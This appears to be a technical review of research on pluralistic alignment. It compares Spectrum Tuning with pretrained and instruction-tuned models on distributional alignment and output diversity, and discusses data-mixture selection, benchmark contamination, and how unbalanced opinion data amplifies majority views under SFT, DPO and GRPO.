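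The results for two opinion datasets show how this happens. In the table, "divergence" means the Jensen-Shannon divergence from a country's answers, and the other columns are about predicting individual respondents.

| Model | Version | GlobalOpinionQA divergence | World Values Survey loss | World Values Survey accuracy | World Values Survey calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Pretrained | 0.094 | 1.50 | 42.1% | 0.015 |
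| | Instruction-tuned | 0.270 | 4.10 | 40.4% | 0.223 |
| | Spectrum-tuned | 0.077 | 1.36 | 42.6% | 0.006 |
| Qwen3 14B | Pretrained | 0.088 | 1.74 | 41.1% | 0.020 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 0.274 | 4.35 | 40.6% | 0.191 |
| | Spectrum-tuned | 0.090 | 1.48 | 44.3% | 0.017 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pretrained | 0.108 | 1.57 | 41.6% | 0.012 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 0.163 | 1.76 | 39.4% | 0.024 |
| | Spectrum-tuned | 0.091 | 1.42 | 41.7% | 0.005 |

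Instruction tuning lowered Gemma's accuracy by less than two points but nearly tripled its loss, from 1.50 to 4.10. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 22% and under 2% for the answer the respondent gave. When the instruction-tuned model is wrong, it assigns almost no probability to the respondent's answer.

Calibration error measures the same problem. The team sorted predictions into ten bands by the probability the model gave them, then averaged the gap between that probability and the share of predictions that were right. If a model gives its answers an 80% probability and 60% of them are right, the gap is 0.20. The instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models were worse calibrated than their pretrained versions on all five datasets.

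The same happens with data other than opinions. Across six pairs of models, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7% and calibration error by 13.1%. Putting the questions in chat format added another 2.74% to the error. The instruction-tuned Llama did best with the plain format for pretrained models, whereas Gemma and Qwen did best with a chat prompt, so the format may account for a little of the difference between Llama and the other two.

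Sorensen and colleagues did not test what causes the loss of steerability. They suggest that instruction tuning gives models expectations too strong for a few examples to override, or that it concentrates too much on tasks with one right answer. Dierking and colleagues have since found experimental support for a similar explanation. They trained models to answer multiple-choice questions from one side of a cultural disagreement, such as favoring individualism over collectivism. Whether trained with SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning, the models became steadily worse at answering from the other side when prompted to, mostly because they could no longer recognize which answer matched the requested view. Briefly training Llama on that recognition task alone raised its steerability from near zero to over 90%. The ability was evidently easy to restore, but these prompts stated the view outright,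 whereas a model in Spectrum Suite usually has to infer it from examples.

Studies differ on which stage of post-training reduces output diversity most. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree", to which 95% of the replies were "oak". In three open training pipelines with saved intermediate versions, SFT moved models further toward the answers most models give than any other stage did. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared two lines of models trained in the same three stages and found that each lost diversity at a different stage. When and how sharply diversity fell varied with the training data. This fits the argument above that the same loss function narrows or broadens a model's output depending on whether the target answers vary.

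### How much Spectrum Tuning improves on pretraining

On the multiple-choice tasks in the test split, Spectrum Tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 15 comparisons with the pretrained model and tied in the other. Accuracy improved in only 3, fell in 2 and did not change significantly in 10. The largest fall was Llama's, from 42.0% to 33.4% on a synthetic dataset of flight preferences. For free-text outputs, the loss fell in 4 comparisons, rose in 1 and tied in 28.

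Loss would fall without a change in accuracy if the model's first choice stayed the same and its other probabilities improved. But part of the improvement could come from learning the format. A pretrained model puts some probability on text that is not an answer option, which raises its loss. Gemma's loss on the World Values Survey fell by 0.14, which is how much it would fall if 13% of the model's probability moved from invalid text to the answer options. Training on ordinary benchmark questions in the same format also gave most of the reduction in multiple-choice loss, so the 14 wins are weak evidence that the models learned anything about people.

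The distributional tests are cleaner because they remove the advantage of knowing the format. The team gave the model a description and a question but no examples, then rescaled its probabilities on the valid answers to total 100% before comparing them with the population. Before rescaling, pretrained models put only about half their probability on valid answers, compared with more than 90% after Spectrum Tuning.

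Spectrum Tuning improved distributional alignment in 10 of 21 comparisons on seven datasets, tied in 10 and made it worse in 1. Sorensen and colleagues believe it is the first method to beat pretrained models at distributional alignment on unseen datasets. Instruction tuning made alignment worse in every case except for Llama on a task about drawing colored balls from an urn.

Spectrum Tuning also helped most in proportion on that urn task, cutting Llama's divergence from 0.124 to 0.032 and Gemma's from 0.071 to 0.021. The team wrote the task, and it closely resembles the random draws that make up a sixth of the training sequences. Spectrum Tuning helped less on opinion data. On GlobalOpinionQA, divergence fell by 18% for Gemma and 16% for Llama, and hardly changed for Qwen. On the Habermas data, where UK residents chose between two opposing statements, it changed by no more than 0.004 for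 any model.

Some of the remaining divergence on the Habermas data may be sampling noise. In the one printed example, every share is a multiple of 4%, as it would be with 25 respondents. With samples that small, even a model that predicted the true national shares exactly would differ from the recorded shares by a few hundredths.

These results probably understate what the method can do. After the main experiments, the team suspected that 19 updates had been too few, so they tried smaller batches. With 512 sequences per batch, which gives about 76 updates, divergence on GlobalOpinionQA was 28% lower than the pretrained model's for Gemma, 15% lower for Qwen and 23% lower for Llama. Accuracy on the World Values Survey was 2.6 to 4.1 points higher than the pretrained models'. However, Gemma's loss in predicting individual answers in the Habermas data rose from 2.47 to 3.53. The team chose this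 batch size after seeing results on the test tasks, so these figures may slightly overstate the gains.

### Getting many different valid answers

A model that spreads its probability properly should also produce more variety across repeated samples. The team wrote 22 tasks with answers that a program can check, such as naming a US state, a car brand or a prime number. They sampled 100 outputs per task and called the number of distinct valid ones the yield. The highest possible average yield is well below 100 because some tasks have few valid answers, such as picking a whole number from 1 to 10.

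When the prompt contained only a description, Gemma's average yield was 40.5 after Spectrum Tuning, compared with 6.2 for the better of its pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. The corresponding figures were 32.2 and 10.1 for Qwen, and 37.4 and 24.0 for Llama. Averaged over the three models, yield was 36.7 after Spectrum Tuning, 11.7 for the instruction-tuned versions and 5.8 for the pretrained ones.

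The instruction-tuned and pretrained models scored low for different reasons. More than 70% of the instruction-tuned models' outputs were valid, but for Gemma and Qwen only about 5% of the valid ones were distinct. Pretrained models repeated themselves much less, but fewer than 20% of their outputs were valid, because without examples they often did not produce what the description asked for. After Spectrum Tuning, over 60% of outputs were valid and about half of those were distinct.

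Three examples in the prompt remove most of the pretrained models' disadvantage. With a description and three examples, the pretrained models had an average yield of 44.2, compared with 49.2 after Spectrum Tuning and 20.7 for the instruction-tuned versions. So the sixfold improvement over pretraining comes mainly from learning to follow a description, and the improvement in variety is much smaller. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes output more random, did not change the ranking much. When the team chose the best temperature for each model, Spectrum Tuning still had the highest yield in eight of nine settings.

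Paid raters also judged Gemma's answers to open-ended chat prompts. On one set of 100 prompts, Spectrum Tuning gave significantly more distinct valid answers than either alternative. On another set, it did no better than the pretrained model given a few examples. Many prompts in the second set had requirements such as "In five words", which the Spectrum-tuned model often ignored.

### Which outputs the loss should cover

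In another set of runs, the team kept the data the same and changed which tokens counted toward the loss. The table shows multiple-choice loss relative to the standard method, averaged over models and tasks.

| Training | Multiple-choice loss | Divergence from target | Yield, description only | Yield, three examples | Yield, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every output (standard) | 1.00 | 0.069 | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 |
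| First output only | 1.03 | 0.067 | 37.9 | 33.0 | 44.0 |
| Last output only | 1.02 | 0.103 | 17.1 | 35.4 | 39.6 |
| All tokens, including questions | 1.01 | 0.075 | 33.0 | 40.6 | 47.1 |
| None (pretrained) | 1.19 | 0.083 | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |

Training on the first output alone matches populations as well as the full method does, because the model predicts that output without any examples. This version is close to ordinary SFT, with one prompt and one answer, except that the answers come from many people or from a random process. However, when the prompt contains examples but no description, yield drops to 33.0, below that of the pretrained model.

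Training on the last output alone has the opposite effect. The model always has plenty of examples during training, so it never has to rely on the description, and its divergence ends up worse than with no training at all. Training on all tokens is slightly worse on nearly every measure, perhaps because some of the model's few updates go toward learning to predict survey questions. Multiple-choice loss differs by 3% or less between the four versions, so the choice of which outputs to train on matters much more for matching a population and producing variety than for predicting an individual's next answer.

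The team also started from the instruction-tuned weights instead of the pretrained ones. Average divergence fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as with the standard method, and yield from a description rose from 11.7 to 33.4. Most of the narrowing from instruction tuning is therefore reversible, though these results don't show whether such a model would still be good at chat.

The method also depends on how the format markers are initialized. Pretrained models have no useful representation of the two or three special tokens that mark each part, so the standard method copies representations from the instruction-tuned model. Starting them at random values instead raised multiple-choice loss to 1.44 times the standard figure, compared with 1.19 for the untrained model. Starting them from the representations of ordinary angle brackets gave 1.43, but also the lowest divergence in that comparison,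 0.063. Nineteen updates may be too few to learn what a new marker means. Anyone applying the method to a model with no instruction-tuned version would have to solve this problem first.

### What the method costs

Spectrum-tuned models are poor assistants. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, Gemma scored 0.407 after Spectrum Tuning, while its instruction-tuned version scored 0.806. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares chat replies, the scores were 5.9 and 53.8. The pretrained Gemma scored 0.436 and 6.9 on the two tests, so Spectrum Tuning did little damage to these skills but didn't improve them. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the Spectrum-tuned models were also close to the pretrained ones and usually behind the instruction-tuned ones.

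Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the best single chat reply may fundamentally conflict with covering many views well. A developer might then need a separate model for each goal, or a way to combine two models when generating text.

The models also have no safety guardrails. They generate text to fit whatever description and examples they are given, so a prompt with several hateful comments would probably produce another. Pretrained models do this too, and the team worked only with models whose pretrained versions were already public. The team says a developer who wants to restrict a model's dangerous capabilities would have to modify the method, for example by adding refusals.

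All the experiments used models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The team sees no reason why larger models would behave differently but has not tested any.

Baldelli and colleagues offer partial evidence on model size. They took 12 already post-trained models, from 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, and trained them on prompts asking for a random number from one of 24 families of distributions, then tested them on 12 other families. The study isn't a replication, because its data contain no opinions and the models were already post-trained. The Wasserstein distance from the correct distribution fell for nearly every model, typically to between a half and a quarter of its former value. The models also gave more varied answers to requests in ordinary language, such as naming a random city. Some got worse at other tasks, especially arithmetic, by amounts that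 varied between models.

Sorensen's doctoral dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), describes the most direct successor, OptICL. This system, from the same research group, builds on Spectrum Tuning to predict how a particular person will judge something, and it achieved the best results to date on that task. The task is narrower than matching a population and makes more direct use of the annotator IDs in the mixture.

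## What changes when only part of the mixture is used

Training on all of Spectrum Suite doesn't show which parts are responsible for the results. In one experiment that bears on this, Sorensen and colleagues trained the same three pretrained models on ordinary benchmark questions with one right answer, written in the Spectrum format, and compared the results with training on an equally small sample of Spectrum Suite.

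### Format, content and size

The benchmark set has about 3,900 sequences, which matches the size of the capability split, so it apparently contains the same eight benchmarks. The table averages results over the three models and gives loss relative to the full method.

| Training data | Sequences | Multiple-choice loss | Divergence from target | Yield, description only | Yield, three examples | Yield, both |
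|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained) | 0 | 1.19 | 0.083 | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Benchmark questions | 3,900 | 1.03 | 0.111 | 12.7 | 21.2 | 39.5 |
| Sample of Spectrum Suite | 3,900 | 1.03 | 0.086 | 21.8 | 35.5 | 40.8 |
| Full training split | 38,800 | 1.00 | 0.069 | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 |

The full method lowered multiple-choice loss by 0.19, and training on the benchmark questions alone lowered it by 0.16. Those questions contain nothing about what any particular person thinks, so most of the gain comes from the format. Some of the gain may not require training, because this loss depends heavily on how the format markers are initialized, and the experiment did not test an untrained model with the markers copied from the instruction-tuned one.

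Divergence is a better test of content because knowing the format doesn't improve a model's score. Training on the benchmark questions made divergence a third worse than no training, as expected, since each question has one right answer. Training on the small sample of Spectrum Suite left divergence about the same, and only the full split improved it.

When the prompt contains only a description, yield depends on both the content and the amount of training data. Training on the benchmark questions raises yield by 6.9, switching to Spectrum data adds another 9.1, and using more data adds 14.9, for a total increase of 30.9. When the prompt has three examples and no description, training on the benchmark questions lowers yield from 37.2 to 21.2, almost the same as the instruction-tuned models (21.5). When the prompt has both a description and examples, the models trained on the two small training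 sets differ by only 1.3, and both do worse than the pretrained models.

Training on a smaller sample can also mean fewer weight updates. If the team kept its batches of 2,048 sequences, the sample of 3,900 allows only about two updates, compared with 19 for the full split. More updates help even without new data. When the team trained on the full split in batches of 256, yield from a description rose from 36.7 to 45.9 and divergence fell from 0.069 to 0.063. Training on the small sample in batches of about 200 would give it 19 updates and separate the effect of less data from the effect of fewer updates. Work on SubPOP, a large set of survey answers by population group, varied the amount of survey data directly.

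### What the experiment leaves out

The experiment replaces the whole mixture rather than removing the surveys, the debate posts or the hate-speech labels one at a time, so it can't show that any of them is necessary. Sorensen and colleagues leave for future work the question of which data matter most.

The effect of using only part of the mixture would be hard to measure with the main training settings. The hate-speech ratings make up 1,000 sequences, about half of one weight update. The ChangeMyView tasks amount to roughly one update and OpinionQA to one and a half. Removing any of them would barely change the training, and the effect could easily be too small to distinguish from noise.

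Computing time is another obstacle. Training on four A100 GPUs took about 16 hours for Llama, 26 for Gemma and 30 for Qwen, or about 72 hours in total for each version of the mixture. Leaving out each of the 39 training sources in turn would take nearly four months on the same GPUs.

Removing one dataset at a time could still mislead. Suppose OpinionQA and the Polis votes teach a model much the same thing. Removing either one would change little, so a researcher might conclude that neither matters, even though removing both would make the model much worse. Finding such cases requires training on different combinations of data, and even six groups of data have 63 possible combinations.

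Researchers have therefore looked for more efficient ways to choose a subset. Two recent methods are meant for ordinary chat and reasoning models, and neither was tested on how well a model represents different people. They still show how selection works and what it tends to discard.

### Filtering preference pairs

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five public DPO datasets. The researchers trained the same models on each dataset with identical settings and averaged the scores on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction following. They then filtered all five into a new mixture, UltraMix, which went through three versions.

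| DPO data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 58.11 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, 187,000 pairs | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The datasets are much more specialized than the averages show. Code-Preference-Pairs raised Llama's score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, from 57.9 to 70.7, more than any other dataset did. It also lowered the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1.

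To build the first version, the team had a language model label each prompt by task type, difficulty and quality, and a separate reward model score both replies. They kept a pair only if its prompt was labeled good or excellent and not very easy, and the reward model gave the higher score to the reply recorded as preferred. They then dropped pairs whose preferred reply scored in the bottom quarter for its dataset, using a much stricter cutoff for the code dataset, and removed duplicates. This left 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than TuluDPO.

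The check against the reward model matters most for pluralism. In four of the five datasets, the reward model's ranking matched the recorded preference in only 70–80% of pairs. Djuhera and colleagues treat the rest as pairs in the wrong order. Some surely are, but others may record a real difference in taste, since most of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 was not pure error. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a blunt answer, 40% prefer a cautious one, and the reward model scores the blunt one higher. The check deletes every choice made by the 40%, so the remaining choices all favor the blunt answer. That may be reasonable when training a helpful assistant, but the developer of a pluralistic model wants to keep that disagreement in the data.

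The first version beat TuluDPO on average but did worse on code and instruction following. With Llama, it also did worse on MATH, a set of competition math problems. In response, the team added 17,000 math and code pairs, then 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with slightly weaker prompts. The final version is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and beats it by 2.1 points for Llama and 2.5 for Qwen. It also beats TuluDPO on all six other models tested, while the first version lost on two of them.

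It is less clear why the additions helped. The team credits the extra mathematics and code and a larger share of instruction-following data. But in its published breakdown, mathematics falls from 24.8% to 22.1% of the mixture, and coding from 17.3% to 14.5%, after a step that added only mathematics and code. Those figures can't all be right, so they are poor support for any explanation based on the balance of tasks.

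### Estimating how 309 tasks relate

*From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (Chanda, Sureka and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskMixPGM, a method that sets each task's share of the training data without using benchmark scores. The method starts from 309 tasks in public collections such as FLAN and T0, which rewrite older datasets as instructions. Many of the tasks overlap, and some are different prompts for the same dataset.

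The team fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2-7B on each task, using an adapter (a small set of added weights). Each of the 309 models then scored held-out examples from every task, which took 95,481 evaluations. If $P_i(y)$ is the probability that the model trained on task $i$ gives to a recorded answer $y$, the affinity between tasks $i$ and $j$ is

$$S_{ij} = \tfrac12\left[\operatorname*{avg}_{\text{task } j} \ln\frac{P_i(y)}{P_j(y)} + \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{task } i} \ln\frac{P_j(y)}{P_i(y)}\right].$$

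The team averages the log probabilities per token. A model usually does best on its own task, so most affinities are negative. An affinity near zero means the two models are almost interchangeable.

This measure should suit opinion data fairly well. Survey answers can't be predicted with certainty, but that uncertainty affects both models in each ratio, so much of it cancels out. Computing the measure for Spectrum Suite's 70 training tasks would also be feasible, requiring 70 adapters and 4,900 evaluations. The result could show whether OpinionQA and Polis are redundant.

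TaskMixPGM then chooses shares $w_i$, which add up to 1, to maximize

$$\rho\sum_i d_i w_i \;-\; \tfrac12\sum_{i\ne j} S_{ij}\,w_i w_j \;-\; \tfrac{\tau}{2}\sum_i w_i^2,$$

where $d_i$ is the sum of task $i$'s affinities with all the others. The $\rho$ term favors tasks that have a lot in common with the rest of the pool. The middle term discourages large shares for two similar tasks, and the $\tau$ term spreads the weight out. Without the $\tau$ term, the best mixture found for the real data was a single task, linear algebra problems.

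Take an invented pool of two survey tasks and one hate-speech task. The survey tasks have an affinity of −0.1 with each other and −0.5 with the hate-speech task, so the totals are −0.6, −0.6 and −1.0. With $\tau = 1$, the best share for each survey task is

$$w = \frac{3 + 0.8\rho}{9.8},$$

up to a limit of 0.5. If $\rho$ is 1/3, all three tasks get equal shares. If it is 1, the survey tasks get 39% each and hate speech gets 22%. Dropping the penalty for similarity would change that to about 47% each and 7%, so the penalty protects the unusual task. If $\rho$ is 2.5, hate speech gets nothing at all.

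That last setting is equivalent to the one Chanda and colleagues used, once $\rho$ is adjusted for the number of tasks. They chose it before fine-tuning to keep about two thirds of the pool. The resulting mixture uses 206 of the 309 tasks, with 65% of the weight on T0. Removing the penalty for similarity at this setting would move only 3.5% of the weight. A much simpler rule based on each task's total affinity gives nearly the same mixture. So the results below are mainly evidence for favoring broadly related tasks, and provide little evidence about the value of modeling every pair.

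Excluding the 103 tasks with the lowest totals is a problem for anyone who wants to cover minority views. If one group of annotators judges posts differently from everyone else, models trained on other people's ratings will predict that group's ratings poorly. Its affinity will be low because its judgments differ, which is also why a pluralistic mixture should include it. Chanda and colleagues warn that the method may give too little weight to small or specialized tasks, including safety data and data in particular languages, and recommend checking the mixture for such gaps.

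### How well the chosen mixture did

The team tested the mixture on Qwen2-7B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen3.5-9B, with 25,000 and 50,000 training examples and six benchmarks. TaskMixPGM scored highest in 32 of these 36 comparisons against a random sample, equal shares, shares proportional to dataset size, and two earlier selection methods, SMART and LESS.

| Model | Examples | TaskMixPGM, average score | Next best, average score |
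|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 25,000 | 39.17 | 37.88 (SMART) |
| Qwen2-7B | 50,000 | 39.33 | 38.09 (random) |
| Llama 2 7B | 25,000 | 27.93 | 26.72 (SMART) |
| Llama 2 7B | 50,000 | 28.66 | 27.14 (LESS) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25,000 | 48.17 | 44.98 (LESS) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50,000 | 51.66 | 46.07 (LESS) |

Many of the individual gains are tiny. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, Llama 2 scored 0.17 points higher with TaskMixPGM than with equal shares, but the reported standard deviation is about 1.3 points. The consistent lead in the averages is more convincing, especially since the team calculated the mixture from Qwen2-7B and reused it for the other two models.

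The larger gaps for Qwen3.5-9B need careful interpretation. After fine-tuning on SMART's data, the model scored about 13%, close to guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. After 25,000 examples, a model this capable more likely lost the ability to answer in the expected format than forgot everything it knew. The comparison doesn't include scores from before fine-tuning, so part of TaskMixPGM's lead may come from damaging the model less than the other mixtures did.

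### Checking the task pool for benchmark questions

Chanda and colleagues also searched 6.07 million examples from their pool for the questions in the six benchmarks. They looked for exact duplicates, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and prompt wrappers, and for shared runs of 13 tokens.

| Benchmark | Test items | Exact duplicates | Items sharing a 13-gram | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 5,761 | 0 | 30 | 0.5% |
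| GPQA | 1,192 | 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| IFEval | 541 | 0 | 5 | 0.9% |
| MATH, hardest level | 1,324 | 0 | 275 | 20.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0 | 112 | 0.9% |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 756 | 0 | 1 | 0.1% |

The MATH figure is the most concerning. A shared run of 13 tokens can be a stock phrase or common expression, but it can also be most of a copied problem with a number changed. The team says these matches need further review and does not resolve them. It also lists semantic matching among its checks but reports no separate results for it. The audit is therefore good evidence against verbatim copies but weak evidence against reworded ones.

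The MATH matches could have had only a limited effect. A training set of 50,000 examples is under 1% of the pool, so most matching examples were probably never used for training, although a small task with a large share of the mixture could be an exception. Llama 2 scored below 2% on these problems with every mixture, which would be unlikely if it had memorized a fifth of them. The overall result doesn't depend on MATH either, since excluding it would raise TaskMixPGM's average lead over LESS from 5.6 to 6.1 points for Qwen3.5-9B with 50,000 examples. Auditing the actual training sets would be more useful than auditing the whole pool, and would take much less work.

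Chanda and colleagues distinguish copied items from related tasks. Their pool includes AQuA and StrategyQA, which train the kind of multi-step reasoning BBH tests. They rightly consider this normal for general-purpose training, but it can still distort a comparison between mixtures.

### When benchmark scores choose the data

A developer who tries several subsets and keeps the one with the best benchmark score will tend to keep data that resembles the benchmark. This can happen even if no test item is in the training data. Suppose a developer picks sources for a pluralistic model by their effect on GlobalOpinionQA. OpinionQA has an advantage over Polis because, like GlobalOpinionQA, it consists of survey questions with lists of options. It could be chosen even if Polis would help the model more in predicting how people react to statements written by other citizens.

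UltraMix is the clearer case of the two. Its first version, built from general rules about quality, beat TuluDPO by 0.20 points for Llama and 0.92 for Qwen. The other 1.88 and 1.57 points came from additions the team designed after seeing where that version fell short, and the team measured the improvement on the same 14 benchmarks. The scores therefore can't separate a general improvement in mathematics, which better mathematics data may well produce, from a closer fit to these particular tests. Results from six additional models show that the recipe isn't specific to two models, but they can't separate the two effects either, because they come from the same 14 benchmarks. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions on which the first version made its largest gain for Llama, call for extra caution because UltraFeedback originally took some of its prompts from that benchmark.

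LESS builds this kind of selection into its method by picking training examples that would change the model's weights in much the same direction as validation examples from the target benchmark would. It then trains a separate model for each benchmark. TaskMixPGM still beat LESS in all 36 comparisons, so selecting data for a specific benchmark does not guarantee the best score on it.

TaskMixPGM avoids the problem when it calculates the mixture, because the formula uses no benchmark data. The pool can still resemble the benchmarks, since the tasks with the highest weights are mostly reading comprehension and question answering, which overlap in form with several of them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that giving every model the same task-specific training could almost erase an apparent lead, and the same check would be useful here. IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions,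 provides mixed evidence. On the two older models, TaskMixPGM lost some of its IFEval comparisons, as one would expect if its advantage came from training on questions. On Qwen3.5-9B, however, its largest wins were on IFEval, by about 10 and 12 points.

### What a separate validation set repairs

The usual remedy is to use a validation set to choose the training data, then report scores on a test set that wasn't used for that choice. How much this helps depends on how different the two sets are.

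Suppose a developer tries 20 subsets of the mixture, and their benchmark scores vary for three independent reasons: how much each subset improves the model in general, how closely it resembles the benchmark, and luck with the particular questions. If each effect is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the 20 will on average score about 3.2 points above the mean, with each effect contributing an average of one third of that difference.

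| Where the developer measures the winner | Expected advantage |
|---|---|
| The questions used to choose it | 3.2 points |
| New questions from the same benchmark | 2.2 points |
| Unrelated tests | 1.1 points |

Splitting one benchmark into validation and test questions removes the gain due to luck, so the developer reports 2.2 instead of 3.2. That figure is accurate for the benchmark but twice the improvement a user would see elsewhere. To remove the effect of resemblance as well, the developer needs a test from a different source, with different topics and preferably a different format. The UltraMix team could have set aside a few of the 14 benchmarks until the recipe was final.

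A validation set also doesn't detect contamination, so developers have to search for duplicates separately. If a training source contains copied benchmark questions, it probably contains some from both the validation and test halves of the benchmark. The source will then raise the validation score, the developer will keep it, and the test score will seem to confirm the choice.

A validation set doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Sorensen and colleagues chose their original training settings by tracking Gemma's performance on held-out training tasks, then reused those settings for Llama and Qwen. This kept the test tasks out of the decision, but the team later judged that the settings gave too few updates.

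For opinion data, the selection also depends on whose opinions are in the validation set. If most of its respondents are American, the selection will favor sources that help predict Americans' answers, and the problem will not show up on a test set with the same respondents.

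## How the balance of opinions in the data shapes the model

The balance of opinions in the training data affects a model directly, whereas the respondents in a validation set affect it through the choice of training data. Liu and colleagues measured the direct effect by training models on two groups' answers in controlled proportions.

The questions came from OpinionQA and were limited to those where two groups' most common answers fall on opposite sides of the scale. There were 200 such questions for Democrats versus Republicans (including people who lean toward either party), 156 for college graduates versus people with at most a high school education, and 104 for evangelical Protestants versus everyone else. Half of each set, the covered questions, was used for training, with 25 paraphrases of each question, which gave 2,500 examples for the party set. The other half, the uncovered questions,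 was left out of training.

Each training question has only two possible answers in the data, one from each group's majority. The team kept the questions fixed and varied group one's share from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. The share is how often group one's answer is the target in SFT, the preferred answer in DPO, or the rewarded answer in GRPO. The team started with pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B and trained them along five paths: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. In the main experiments, only the last stage used unbalanced data.

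If a model's most likely answer matches group one's majority on $n_1$ questions and group two's on $n_2$, its agreement score is

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}.$$

The amplification score is the model's agreement with the majority group minus that group's share of the answers. Suppose group one supplies 70% of the answers, and the trained model matches group one on 90 questions and group two on 10. Its agreement with group one is 0.9, so its amplification is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, or 20 points. If its agreement were 0.6, amplification would be −10 points, although the model would still favor group one.

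The table averages the published amplification scores over the three models and three pairs of groups. Confidence is 0 if a model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it puts all its probability on one option.

| Training path | Amplification, covered questions | Amplification, uncovered questions | Confidence after balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 points | −5.0 points | under 0.25 |
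| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 | about 0.7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 | about 0.5 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 | over 0.9 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 | nearly 0.8 |

On covered questions, amplification was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, pair of groups and path. It persisted when the team repeated the training with other random seeds, started from instruction-tuned models, or added five times as many MMLU questions as opinion questions.

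### Why the models overshoot

Much of the amplification after SFT probably arises because the score uses only the model's most likely answer. Suppose a model trained on a 70/30 split gives group one's answer a probability of 70% on every question, matching the data exactly. Its most likely answer is always group one's, so its agreement is 1.0 and its amplification is 30 points. Averaged over the shares in the table, a model like this would score between 21 and 25 points, depending on whether the team assigned answers to the 25 versions at random or kept the exact split for every question. The SFT models scored 15.4, so they amplified less than a model that matched the data exactly would.

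Liu and colleagues considered this objection and recalculated agreement from full probability distributions. Amplification shrank on every path, most of all for SFT, but remained positive. This second score is also flawed because it compares the model with how the groups actually answered, while the training data contain only each group's majority answer. In the Pew survey described earlier, 58% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans wanted the government to restrict false information. In this experiment's format, every Democratic example would have the answer yes and every Republican example the answer no. A model that reproduced a 70/30 mixture of those examples would answer yes 70% of the time. That is above the 58% among Democrats, so the second score would also put its agreement at 1.0. A simpler test would compare the model's probability of giving group one's answer with that answer's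 share of the training data.

Like other majority labels, these answers leave out the minority within each group, here the 42% of Democrats who did not want restrictions. Liu and colleagues required only that the two groups' majorities differ, and on many of their questions the groups' full distributions are similar. They therefore present their results as describing the two majority positions, not the views of everyone in each group.

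With DPO, the models really do become more lopsided than the data. If group one's answer is preferred in a share $p$ of the comparisons, the DPO loss is lowest when

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\pi$ is the trained model's probability for an answer and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ the probability before DPO. The team used $\beta = 0.1$. With a share of 60%, the odds are multiplied by $1.5^{10}$, about 58, which would turn an even split into 98% for group one. Three passes at a low learning rate probably stop well short of this, but they push in the same direction. Confidence of about 0.7 after balanced training fits this explanation.

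GRPO should in theory go even further, since always giving the more common answer earns the most reward. But it learns only from differences between the eight answers it samples for each prompt. If a model gives one option 99% of the time, all eight answers will match for 92% of prompts, and it will learn almost nothing from those prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO after DPO produced the least amplification because DPO had already made the models so confident that their samples rarely differed.

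A model can therefore show low amplification without representing both groups on each question. A model trained with SFT, DPO and then GRPO on a 70/30 mixture might agree with Democrats on about 70 of 100 questions and with Republicans on the other 30, but it would assign nearly all the probability to one answer on each question. A user asking about gun laws would get only one party's view, and which party's would depend on the question.

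Models that reason before answering showed much less amplification. GPT-5.4 wrote a short chain of reasoning to support each answer in their training data, and the trained models then wrote their own reasoning before choosing an option. Their rate of agreement with group one stayed close to that group's share of the training data. This may be because a model commits to one side while reasoning, and the side varies from question to question. That would also explain why confidence in the final answer was close to 1 whatever the mixture.

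### Questions outside the training data

On questions the data did not cover, the models also shifted toward the group with the larger share, but by less. Most of the shift occurred between shares of 30% and 70%, and agreement leveled off outside that range.

The average distance between agreement and 0.5 indicates the size of the effect. Over all eleven shares, a model whose agreement always equaled the share would average 27 points. For party, Llama averaged 36 on covered questions and 19 on uncovered ones. For education it averaged 37 and 9, so training on some of the questions that divide graduates from people with less education generalized poorly to the others. The models also chose an answer that matched neither majority on 8 to 19% of uncovered questions, but rarely did so on covered ones.

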